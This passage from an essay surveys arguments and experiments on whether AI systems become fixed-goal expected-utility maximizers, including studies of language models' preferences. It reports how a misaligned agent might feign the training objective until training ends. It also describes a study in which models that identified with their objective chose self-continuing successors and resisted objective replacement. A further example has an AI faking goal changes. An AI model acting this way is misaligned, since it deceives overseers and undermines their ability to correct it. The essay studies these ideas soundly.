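and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that follows the policy it would have chosen before the toss is called updateless, and it pays. Garrabrant thinks that agents which are stable when they reflect on themselves are updateless.

If Garrabrant is right, the pump gives such agents no reason to satisfy independence, because they would never pay to flip the switch back. This doesn't show that they violate independence. The agent in the thought experiment could still be maximizing expected utility by choosing the policy that looked best before the toss. His objection removes an argument for independence but doesn't propose a replacement rule. He also doubted that trained AI systems would start out updateless, though he thought that systems able to inspect and modify themselves might quickly become so.

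### Would a capable AI bother?

Bales also disputes the second premise, that capable AI will avoid exploitation. He points out that even organisations under strong competitive pressure don't always avoid it. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. On a three-person board, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X, even if each of them has a consistent ranking. Boards keep voting anyway, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit these preferences, or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

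Greater intelligence might even make it harder to have consistent preferences. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. An agent that notices more about the world can have more detailed preferences, and more of them can conflict.

Being immune to money pumps helps an agent only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the means to do so. For example, nobody can exploit an agent's circular preferences about a rare mineral without having some of the mineral to trade. Most real exploitation uses other methods, such as fraud and threats, which work just as well on an agent that satisfies every axiom.

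Making an AI immune to exploitation takes effort that developers could instead spend on making it better at understanding the stock market, which might save it more money. Full consistency also takes a great deal of computation. And an inconsistent AI that is building its own successor may not want the successor to be consistent. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor would have to lack one of these preferences, and might instead prefer A to C. It would then be willing to pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse.

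Bales concludes that the argument fails. Even its conclusion would predict little without some restriction on the utility function, since any behaviour maximizes some function. He accepts a weaker claim, that developers' efforts will probably make advanced AI more like agents that nobody can exploit. He expects this most in situations the AI often encounters, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI might therefore behave like a maximizer in most of its dealings with humans without being one in general.

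### A pressure towards coherence

Grace had earlier defended a similar claim. She argues that incoherence creates pressure to change, which can come from the agent itself, its developers, or competition with more coherent agents. She gives the example of an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with extra morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than they had for $5. The program's developers have a reason to change how it makes decisions, and so does the program itself if its goal is for its owner to have both money and a good membership.

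Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure like twelve, and is unlikely to acquire a strange new goal that makes its old behaviour consistent. It will then waste less, so it will usually pursue its original goals more effectively. But she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years under it.

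The pressure also doesn't affect everything that acts. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices could frustrate. A system with learned habits but no such preferences has nothing to make coherent, although its developers might still want it to stop wasting their money.

The strength of the coherence argument depends on which axiom an agent violates. It is strongest against circular preferences, because an agent that has them can protect itself only by refusing swaps it prefers. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a sure loss without ever acting against its preferences, though it may miss gains of the kind that Wentworth and Lorell describe. An agent that violates independence has to stick to its plans to avoid a sure loss, even ones it would no longer choose.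 An agent that violates only continuity faces no sure loss.

Whether avoiding exploitation forces an agent to maximize expected utility also depends on what the agent does. An AI that trades all day with strangers who can study its past choices will probably lose either its circular preferences about what it trades or its money. An agent can also lose something without a trader exploiting it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If the administrator cares only about the number of lives saved, buying the transplant and refusing the machine wastes lives even if nobody profits from the mistake. But if a household robot has circular preferences about which room to clean first, they do almost no harm, so neither the robot nor its developers have much reason to remove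 them.

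## Whether trained or self-modifying agents end up with fixed goals

An agent that is immune to every money pump today can still want something quite different next year. Coherence arguments are about whether an agent's preferences fit together, but a maximizer in the sense defined earlier also needs one utility function that keeps fitting its choices in new situations. A programmer can write such a function into a small program, like the clip table in the workshop. But developers train the most capable AI systems rather than writing their goals by hand, and future systems may rewrite themselves. Whether these systems are maximizers therefore depends partly on how training and self-modification affect their goals.

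### Wrapper-minds

A capable AI can use the same skills for many different tasks. According to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, many arguments about dangerous AI rest on the assumption that an outer layer never changes and directs all of these skills towards one final goal. nostalgebraist calls this layer a wrapper, and an agent that has one a wrapper-mind, which is a fixed-goal agent. nostalgebraist questions whether the goal would stay fixed, not whether the agent's preferences would be consistent.

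People plan well in almost every part of life without a wrapper. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love rocket engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty, and few people would think anything had gone wrong. Humans also became far more capable than other apes without acquiring a fixed goal. Programs like AlphaGo have something like a wrapper, a search for winning moves that their designers added on purpose. But nostalgebraist points out that they play well even without it.

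In the usual argument that goals stay fixed, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. Dung's paperclip maximizer keeps its goal for the same reason. nostalgebraist accepts this argument, but it explains only why an agent would keep a fixed goal, not how it would come to have one.

An agent can also change what it pursues without changing its final goal. Stuart Russell and others have proposed building AI that is uncertain about what humans want and tries to find out. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 95% chance that fetching coffee is worth +1 to people, and a 5% chance that it has badly misunderstood them and fetching it is worth −10²⁵. The expected utility is about −5 × 10²³, so the robot doesn't fetch the coffee until it has learned more. Its plans may change every day while its final goal remains to do what people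 want.

### Why goals might settle down

Rob Bensinger, another LessWrong writer, argues that an agent with changing goals is like a group of agents fighting over resources. He imagines that Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Alice and the werewolf want different things, so once Alice can, she will try to chain the werewolf up, cure herself or change what the werewolf wants. They could also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal.

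Suppose Alice wants a switch on, the werewolf wants it off, and each pays a dollar per flip to change it twelve times a year. Together they waste $24 annually. Both would do better if they left the switch on and spent the money on something the werewolf wanted. Neither needs a stable goal to prefer this arrangement, because both can want stability while disagreeing about whose goal should prevail.

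This works best for goals that conflict and recur. A child who loves spaceships and grows up to be a physicist has no such conflict, and people often welcome changes like this. If a change happens only once, the later self can't bargain with the earlier one, though the earlier one may still try to prevent the change. The compromise also has to cover every situation the agent might face, as with the committee of subagents.

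Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI safety, argues in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* that training can push agents toward a fixed goal. Suppose a training process scores an agent by some rule R and adjusts it whenever it scores badly. In a narrow environment, the agent can score well through good habits alone, just as a calculator can do arithmetic without caring about it. In sufficiently varied environments, however, any goal that merely tends to go along with R will conflict with it somewhere, so the agent will score badly there and training will correct it. Only an agent that aims at R itself will do well everywhere.

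Ruthenis also argues that the agent would come to care about nothing else. For example, a delivery robot might like to stop and look at the view. This does no harm when its battery is full, but in training runs where the battery barely lasts, stopping makes it fail to deliver its parcels. Training would therefore gradually remove its interest in the view. Ruthenis doesn't expect a perfect wrapper-mind to result, and thinks the process may stop halfway, as it did with humans.

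In the comments, a critic replied that Ruthenis had treated how an agent is organized and what it wants as one question. A wrapper-mind that wants something other than R may realize that training will change it if it scores badly, and so pursue R until training ends. It would score as well as an agent that really wanted R. Ruthenis agreed that training might well produce an agent with the wrong goal.

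The same problem can arise even if the agent isn't pretending. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. It might learn to do that, or it might learn to predict what label the human engineer would give. Either way it would score perfectly in training, but the two predictions would differ on code written to fool the engineer.

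The critic also thought the argument risked becoming a tautology. If someone describes a trained agent that doesn't pursue R, Ruthenis can always answer that its training was not varied enough. The claim is then only that if we select hard enough for agents that pursue R, we will get them.

Ruthenis responded with a narrower argument. If an environment is too varied for an agent to store all the habits it needs, the agent must be able to work out new ones as it goes, and training would shape this ability to serve R. But Ruthenis was unsure whether the ability would take the form of a fixed wrapper or emerge from many competing values. The critic saw no reason why an agent with many values couldn't use it as a tool and then carry on as before. I think the critic is right, because a person can plan a wedding in June and a tax return in July with the same skills and without one goal that covers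 both. Ruthenis's remaining argument supports general planning ability much better than a fixed goal.

### Values that depend on the situation

DragonGod's view that training strengthens particular ways of acting in particular situations comes from shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed to explain how agents learn values. According to the theory, an agent ends up with a collection of values, each of which influences it only in some situations.

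DragonGod's main evidence comes from animals. Evolution selected mammals for how well they passed on their genes, but they ended up valuing play, friendship and much else for its own sake. So a process that selects for one thing can produce agents that want many other things. Ruthenis's critic suggested that this may have happened because no small mutation was available that would have made humans plan for genetic fitness. AI training could differ in this respect, so the evidence from animals is suggestive but not decisive.

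Pope adds that a new situation can lead an agent to form new values. Suppose someone with ordinary values, such as being kind and not stealing, has to decide which charity to support. These values give little guidance, so the person considers utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. But utilitarianism also applies to situations that the old values covered, and sometimes conflicts with them. The person might then revise utilitarianism, limit it to choices about charity, or reject it. Pope thinks people do roughly this in moral philosophy, and expects learning systems in general to do something similar.

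Expected utility theory can handle some values that depend on context. Someone who wants quiet in a library and noise at a party can have a single utility function that counts noise differently in the two places. Values like the one about charity are a problem if nothing in the person's earlier choices settled what the value would be, because no utility function we found beforehand would keep fitting their choices.

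One reply to DragonGod was that an agent's real fixed goal might be the rule it uses to add and edit its values. But a rule such as "keep new values close to the old ones" does not rank outcomes, so it isn't a utility function.

DragonGod also denied that such agents would turn themselves into maximizers, and would personally refuse a pill that had this effect. Another commenter expected that a superintelligent AI would look at its jumble of influences and tidy them into something more like a utility function, to get more of what it wanted. DragonGod answered that this assumed its own conclusion.

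*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) gives a little evidence about what AI systems do when they can edit themselves. Stroganov let six language models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's replies. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft a new version, test it in conversation, adopt it and repeat, or declare itself finished. In each run, Stroganov gave the model one of three instructions, which were to improve itself, to make itself happier or to do whatever it liked. Each model ran three times under each instruction, for 54 runs.

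Two Claude models stopped rewriting their prompts in every run, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o stopped in one run out of nine, and in a run that Stroganov extended, it was still rewriting its prompt after 101 versions. In most of each model's runs, the prompts included clarity, curiosity and honesty as values. But in 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped at least one of four core groups of values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier one had included. Even the shortest prompt that a model settled on included several things to care about: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

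The prompts show what the models wrote about their values, which may differ from how they behave. Stroganov had a model compare answers from before and after each of 20 changes by GPT-4o, and for none of them could the model reliably tell which answers were better. The models also couldn't edit their underlying networks. The results fit DragonGod's view better than the prediction that agents will turn themselves into maximizers, but an AI with more control over itself and more to gain might act differently.

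### When a maximizer would change its own goal

Even an agent that starts as a maximizer may have reasons to change its utility function. Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning in the Gandhi example but describe exceptions that can arise when other agents respond to what an AI wants.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer will gain 10 clips if Alice helps it, and it promises her a reward that would leave it with 3 fewer. Once she has helped, rewarding her would lose it 3 clips and gain it nothing, so it wouldn't reward her. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI openly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 clips. It will now keep its promise, so Alice helps and the AI ends up with 7 clips. Since 7 clips are better than none under the original utility function, an AI maximizing that function should replace it.

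The change works only if Alice can see it, or at least good evidence of it. An AI that could fake the change would usually prefer to do so, and an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change at all. But an AI that expects to meet enemies could also have a reason to change. It could make itself hate green paperclips so that its enemies produce them to hurt it, and each one would be a gain by its original standard.

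A series of such changes can end very badly by the agent's original standard. In another example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because peace will produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although each change was the best choice by the utility function it had at the time.

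The agent could have protected itself by adding a rule against any later change that would be a loss by its original utility function. But such a rule would give its ally less reason to trust it, and it had made the first change to win that trust. An agent can therefore maximize expected utility at every moment and still have no single utility function that fits its choices over its whole life.

### Building a separate optimizer

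Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, points out that agents with changeable values could build separate optimizers with fixed goals instead of becoming such optimizers themselves. He suggests that these optimizers might be useful, since they could act rather like laws of nature, protecting the worlds people live in and letting people's own values continue to develop. But he warns that agents might build them even if doing so were a terrible idea.

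DragonGod repeated that nobody knows how to design a generally capable maximizer. Nesov answered that this might change within a few years, perhaps with the help of AI. To rule out fixed-goal optimizers, someone would have to show that nobody could build one even on purpose. Nesov thought it was possible to build one, because a designer can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates its plans. He admitted that this would be inefficient at first, and a very bad idea for most goals.

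For example, a language model might suggest a hundred plans for making paperclips and predict how many each would produce. A separate program would then carry out the plan with the highest predicted number. The model could have any mixture of values, as long as it suggested good plans and made honest predictions. Nobody would have to train a fixed goal into the model, because the goal would be in the program.

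A loop that picks the best of a hundred plans suggested by a model supports the any-goal objection better than the claim that humans have diverse goals does. The objection needs only one possible maximizer, so it doesn't matter if training never produces one. But the loop can't choose a plan that the model didn't suggest. If the model's own values affect its suggestions or predictions, the system will partly serve those values instead of the goal it was given. If that goal is to make paperclips, the program also needs a definition of a paperclip that still works when the model's understanding of the world changes. So the loop makes it plausible that someone could build a capable agent with a fixed goal, but not that the agent would maximize expected utility in general. Nesov expected powerful optimization in the long run, but did not say that it would take the form of utility maximization.

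Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems would give a successor their own goals. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on different accounts of what "I" refers to when a model uses it. In one version, "I" was the model's objective, whatever that might be. In others, it was the model's preferences, its numerical weights, the running process or its whole family of models. Each version used 1,200 short dialogues that stated facts about identity but no preferences or intentions.

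Hao and Ho then asked the models how they would set up a more capable successor. The original models chose a successor that followed its human operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their objective did so only 46% of the time, and 44% of the time they chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves. When these models were the last to hold their objective, they passed it on to the successor in 98% of their answers. The original models were just as likely to pass on their preferences when asked about them.

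The models gave multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations and did not build anything. When a maintainer proposed to replace an objective, models that identified with it refused only 8 percentage points more often than the original models. Hao and Ho therefore give some support to the idea that AI systems might pass on their goals, but they did not test whether a successor would keep a goal fixed or maximize anything.

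### Training a chosen goal into an agent

Developers would need no separate loop if training could reliably give an agent whatever goal they chose. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 small agents in mazes. They rewarded each agent for reaching an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. They trained 12 of the agents on one object, and the other 96 first on one object and then on another.

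They then put each agent in new mazes with two objects, and recorded which it reached first. There were 24 possible objects, including some with shapes and a colour the agents had never seen, which made 276 pairs. Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between most of these, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, the researchers gave each object a score s for each agent and predicted that

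P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. The researchers fitted scores to some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. So 24 numbers could summarize most of an agent's preferences over 276 pairs.

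However, these were not simply the preferences that the reward described. Agents tended to generalize from an object's shape more than from its colour. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even if the second lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of training could greatly change an agent's final preferences. An agent can therefore have fairly stable preferences that its developers didn't choose. Brown and Young didn't offer the agents any gambles, so their results don't show whether the scores work as utilities.

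Another group tried to train in a specific attitude to gambles. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted AI agents to be cautious about their own money and other resources, because people could then pay even an agent with bad goals to cooperate. Their target was the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is the agent's gain in dollars. Under this function, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about as much as $38 for sure, so the agent should prefer the gamble to $37 but not to $39. A 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, and raising the prize to a million dollars would add less than a dollar to that.

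The researchers wrote twelve descriptions of a character with this attitude. They gave each description to a copy of a model, then trained the original model to respond as the copy did without seeing the description. The training used 960 open-ended situations, none of them in the format of the main test, which was a choice between options with stated probabilities. They did this with two Qwen models and two Gemma models.

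They also tested the models in formats not used in any of the training, such as making a choice through a software tool or dividing a budget freely. For each Qwen model, the best of the twelve trained versions took the action that was best according to the utility function in 90% or more of cases. Qwen versions trained directly on questions from the main test did so in only 46–57%. With the Gemma models, the directly trained versions did as well or better. The Qwen results are also stronger than a developer should expect from a single attempt, because the best of the twelve versions was chosen after the results were known.

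The clearest problem was with gambles where the agent should be nearly indifferent. The larger Gemma model was too cautious in all of them. It had learned to avoid risk but not how much risk to avoid, and the exact amount distinguishes this utility function from other cautious ones. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended. Dhoot and colleagues show that a written description can change a model's choices in unfamiliar settings, but they have not yet shown that it can accurately install a chosen utility function.

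Users and developers also give language models goals through written instructions, and a model can drift from these goals as it works. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of agents working through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), every agent drifted from its original goal to some degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents could keep pursuing the goal of maximizing a fictional hedge fund's profits, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted in the same direction.

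Goals from training can also compete with an agent's instructions. In one of the small simulated worlds in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed a key that opened nothing. Such useless objects attracted the agent, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. A utility function that counted only reaching the goal would rank the paths equally, so it could not predict the agent's preference for the path with the key.

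## How closely the choices of language models fit a utility function

Researchers can test a language model's preferences much more thoroughly than a person's. They can ask the same question a hundred times without the model remembering its earlier answers, swap the order of the options, and for some models read the exact probability of each answer. Larger models rank very different outcomes quite consistently when asked which they prefer, but those rankings often don't predict how the models behave in other tasks.

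### A utility function for 500 outcomes

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, a program chose which ones to ask about, favouring pairs that seemed close in value.

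A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers fitted a utility function with random noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The model behaves as if it drew a utility for each of the two outcomes from a bell curve and picked the higher, which gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

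This function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. The largest had them in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Random answers would produce them in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are circular.

So far this tests maximizing in the as-if sense, and only for guaranteed outcomes. It can't show that a model's preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident answers as a sign of completeness, but a model with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B". An even split might mean that the model is indifferent, that it can't rank the outcomes, or that it always picks the first option. Adding a small bonus to one outcome would help distinguish the first two cases, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

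The researchers then added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap shrank as models got larger, including for events with no stated probabilities. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

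The fit is better evidence than it may seem, because the scale of the utilities comes from how consistently the model chooses. Two outcomes are far apart in utility if the model almost always picks the same one. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the scale comes from choices between lotteries, and the two scales need not agree. But the average error can be small even if the model violates independence in particular cases, such as Allais's pair of choices.

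In a third test, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the fitted utilities partly predict answers to this different kind of question.

One result bearing on the procedural sense is that simple classifiers could predict a large model's utilities from its internal activity almost as well as the fitted function could. The network therefore contains this information, but it may not use it to choose. Showing that it does would require changing the internal activity and seeing the choices change, as they do when a programmer edits a chess program's scoring.

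Prompt wording probably doesn't explain the rankings, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put a long software problem before the question.

Another of the paper's findings fits badly with a utility function that stays fixed over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or some other sum after 1 to 60 months. The larger the model, the better its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a dollar in n months is worth 1/(1 + kn) dollars now. If k is 0.1, $1,150 in two months is worth $958 now, so a model that followed the curve would take the $1,000. If both payments were delayed by a year, the $1,000 would be worth $455 now and the $1,150 would be worth $479, so the model would choose the $1,150. Offered the same choice again at the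 end of that year, it would switch to the $1,000. The researchers always offered one immediate payment, so they didn't test for such reversals directly.

### Ranking an outcome and working for it

A maximizer that picks the better outcome from a list should also work harder to bring that outcome about, if its work can do so and the extra effort has little downside for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models do this.

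The researchers first repeated the earlier method with four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving lives (of people of different religions, people from different countries, and animals of different species), and the fourth consisted of political policies. They fitted a separate utility function for each model and kind of outcome. These functions predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and never less than 88.9%.

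Each model then wrote essays, grant-proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers compared entries in pairs. One entry was for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other was for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which was better without seeing the outcomes. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

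| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No stated cause | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so chance could easily explain the difference. Noise might hide a small effect, but not one nearly as large as the exhortation's.

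Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. The models weren't already doing their best, since exhortation improved their work, and the judges could detect improvement. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger gaps in quality, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before they wrote didn't help on the essay task, the only one where the researchers tried it.

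The models might have doubted that the sponsor would pay. The last row shows that the prompt's description of the winner's cause can affect the models' work, but developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so this effect could be a learned response to harmful requests. Zhou and Ackerman tried only one way of tying work to an outcome, and they did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

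A judge at a baking contest can rank forty cakes consistently without wanting to bake any of them. Ranking outcomes only requires comparing them when asked, but acting for an outcome also requires that the difference in value affect what the agent does when nobody asks for a comparison. Zhou and Ackerman therefore test whether the same utility function keeps fitting in situations that weren't used to find it, which is one of the conditions a maximizer has to meet. The functions they found fit new questions of the same kind, but not the writing tasks.

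The models may maximize something else, such as how well they follow instructions, which would explain why exhortation works. But this would not be the utility function that the questionnaires measured, and we would have to specify it before looking at the behaviour.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in five frontier models. The models compared 72 entities in pairs and separately ranked 36 of them directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement). When a simulated user asked which of two entities to give money to, the models' advice matched their preferences even more closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give such advice more often when it involved entities they liked less.

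The researchers next told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to entities they preferred, one tended the opposite way, and two showed no clear pattern. The researchers found no evidence of an effect on longer tasks in which the models acted as agents.

The models' preferences unsurprisingly predict their advice about donations, since a request for such advice is much like another ranking question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to rely on their own preferences. Even so, these preferences can affect users who never asked about them.

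A commenter on *do llms have desires*, a LessWrong post about Zhou and Ackerman's study, cited another paper in which models' reports of their motivation matched their choices between tasks. One of the study's authors replied that they had kept the task the same and varied only the outcome. A model that reports liking a task may just be predicting that it will do the task well.

### Utility functions from behaviour

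Researchers can also start from what models do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which an individual's interests can conflict with the group's, including one where the players share a limited resource. The models took on 24 characters, each with its own priorities.

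The researchers fitted a utility function that gave weight to the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also allowed for several kinds of imperfect decision-making, such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the previous move or sometimes choosing at random. This combination was better at predicting choices left out of the fitting than a version that assumed perfect planning. A function fitted to one game also helped somewhat to predict choices in the others. Preferences measured by 15 standard questionnaires and economic tests did not consistently predict how the models played.

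This comes close to meeting the standard for agents with limited computing power, which is that one utility function and a short description of the agent's limits should predict its behaviour in new situations. Allowing for random choices could make a poor theory look better, but it can't explain why a function fitted to one game helps to predict choices in another. However, the prompt assigned the model's priorities, so the fitted utility function describes the model playing a character. The same model playing another character would need a different function.

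Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate a model's beliefs from its preferences. They ask the model what probabilities it assigns to the unknown facts and what decision it would make, then find the utility function that best explains its decisions given those probabilities. Without the probabilities, a model that underestimated how common an illness is could be mistaken for one that gives little weight to missed diagnoses.

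### Tests of the axioms

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on a narrower problem. Each model chose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. It had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

The models' choices were mostly transitive. Claude 4.5 Haiku was consistent in 86% of chains of comparisons, the lowest share, and four models were consistent in all of them. Every model also favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts.

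They did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries. It requires that adding a third investment, worse than both of the others, leave the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other unchanged. If the logarithm of those odds changes by D, the score is

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

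so no change scores 1. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B). A single comparison scores 0.122 if the odds change by a factor of about 15.

A model can fail this test and still rank the two investments in the same order. A maximizer only has to keep the order, so low scores are weaker evidence against maximization in the as-if sense than they might appear. The change matters most when a model is nearly indifferent, because it could then change which option the model chooses. Several models also had a strong position bias, choosing the same letter almost every time when both options were the same investment. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this in their other tests by presenting each choice in both arrangements.

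They also fitted a very short utility function to each model's choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means a stronger aversion to risk. Suppose one investment has a return of 6 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 35. With the β of 0.0031 that the researchers found for Qwen 3 (8B), the investments score 5.6 and 7.8, so the model should prefer the riskier one. With the β of 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B), they score 4.4 and −3.6, and the safer one wins.

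For the seven models whose internal scores were available, the function explained 89–98% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one investment over the other. The function fits well in the as-if sense, and it is much shorter than a list of the choices. But it covers only one kind of decision, made by models that answer without thinking first.

Reasoning before answering seems to change models' preferences as well as make them more consistent. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*, and the models satisfied them more often when they could reason before answering. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, came close to maximizing expected money, taking gambles when their average payoff was higher than the sure amount and refusing them when it was lower. It showed little of the caution that Buchanan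 and Foster found in larger Qwen models that answered immediately.

This result comes closer than the others to the procedural sense, because examples of the model's reasoning show it calculating expected values before it chooses. But it may be treating the question as an arithmetic problem with a right answer, without caring about money. When the researchers prompted it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, even when gambling paid much more on average. It also strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, a kind of preference that lets someone money-pump an agent under very general conditions.

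### One ranking or several

Every method so far that allows for noise assumes a single underlying ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested that assumption on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). The models compared 50 items in each of four areas, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which US city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

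If a model's choices come from a single ranking plus independent noise of the same kind for every item, they should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if the model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it chooses A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In nearly every case, the models violated this condition more than sampling noise could explain. When the prompt wording and the order of the options were held fixed, the violations were statistically significant for every model in every area.

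The test doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues' method, because their function allows the utilities of some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.1 for B and C. The model will choose A over B 57% of the time and B over C almost always, but A over C only 63% of the time. These choices violate the condition even though they all fit the single ranking of A first, B second and C third.

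However, unequal noise can't produce a true cycle, because the outcome with the higher average must win at least half the time. In one of Chawla and colleagues' examples, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking with independent noise of this kind can explain that cycle, unless it is due to sampling error.

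A mixture of rankings can produce circular preferences, for the same reason that a board can have them even when each member's ranking is consistent. Chawla and colleagues fitted a function that picks one of several rankings at random and then chooses by it, with some noise. It often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. On the runaway-car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to fit the choices of Gemma 4 (31B), while fitting those of DeepSeek-R1 (14B) took the equivalent of 4.9. The method was reliable on artificial data for up to four rankings, so the figure of 4.9 is less certain.

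The rankings needn't represent competing values. OLMo 3 (7B) also needed 4.9 rankings to compare city populations, which have only one right order. It might have used different rules of thumb on different occasions.

These results conflict less than they seem to with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that cycles were rare. Many of the 500 outcomes were very different from each other, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, so a model could rank three of them consistently without having a precise utility for any. Chawla and colleagues compared jokes with jokes and cities with cities, which are much more often close in value. Choices can also violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle.

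### Moral rankings that change with the order

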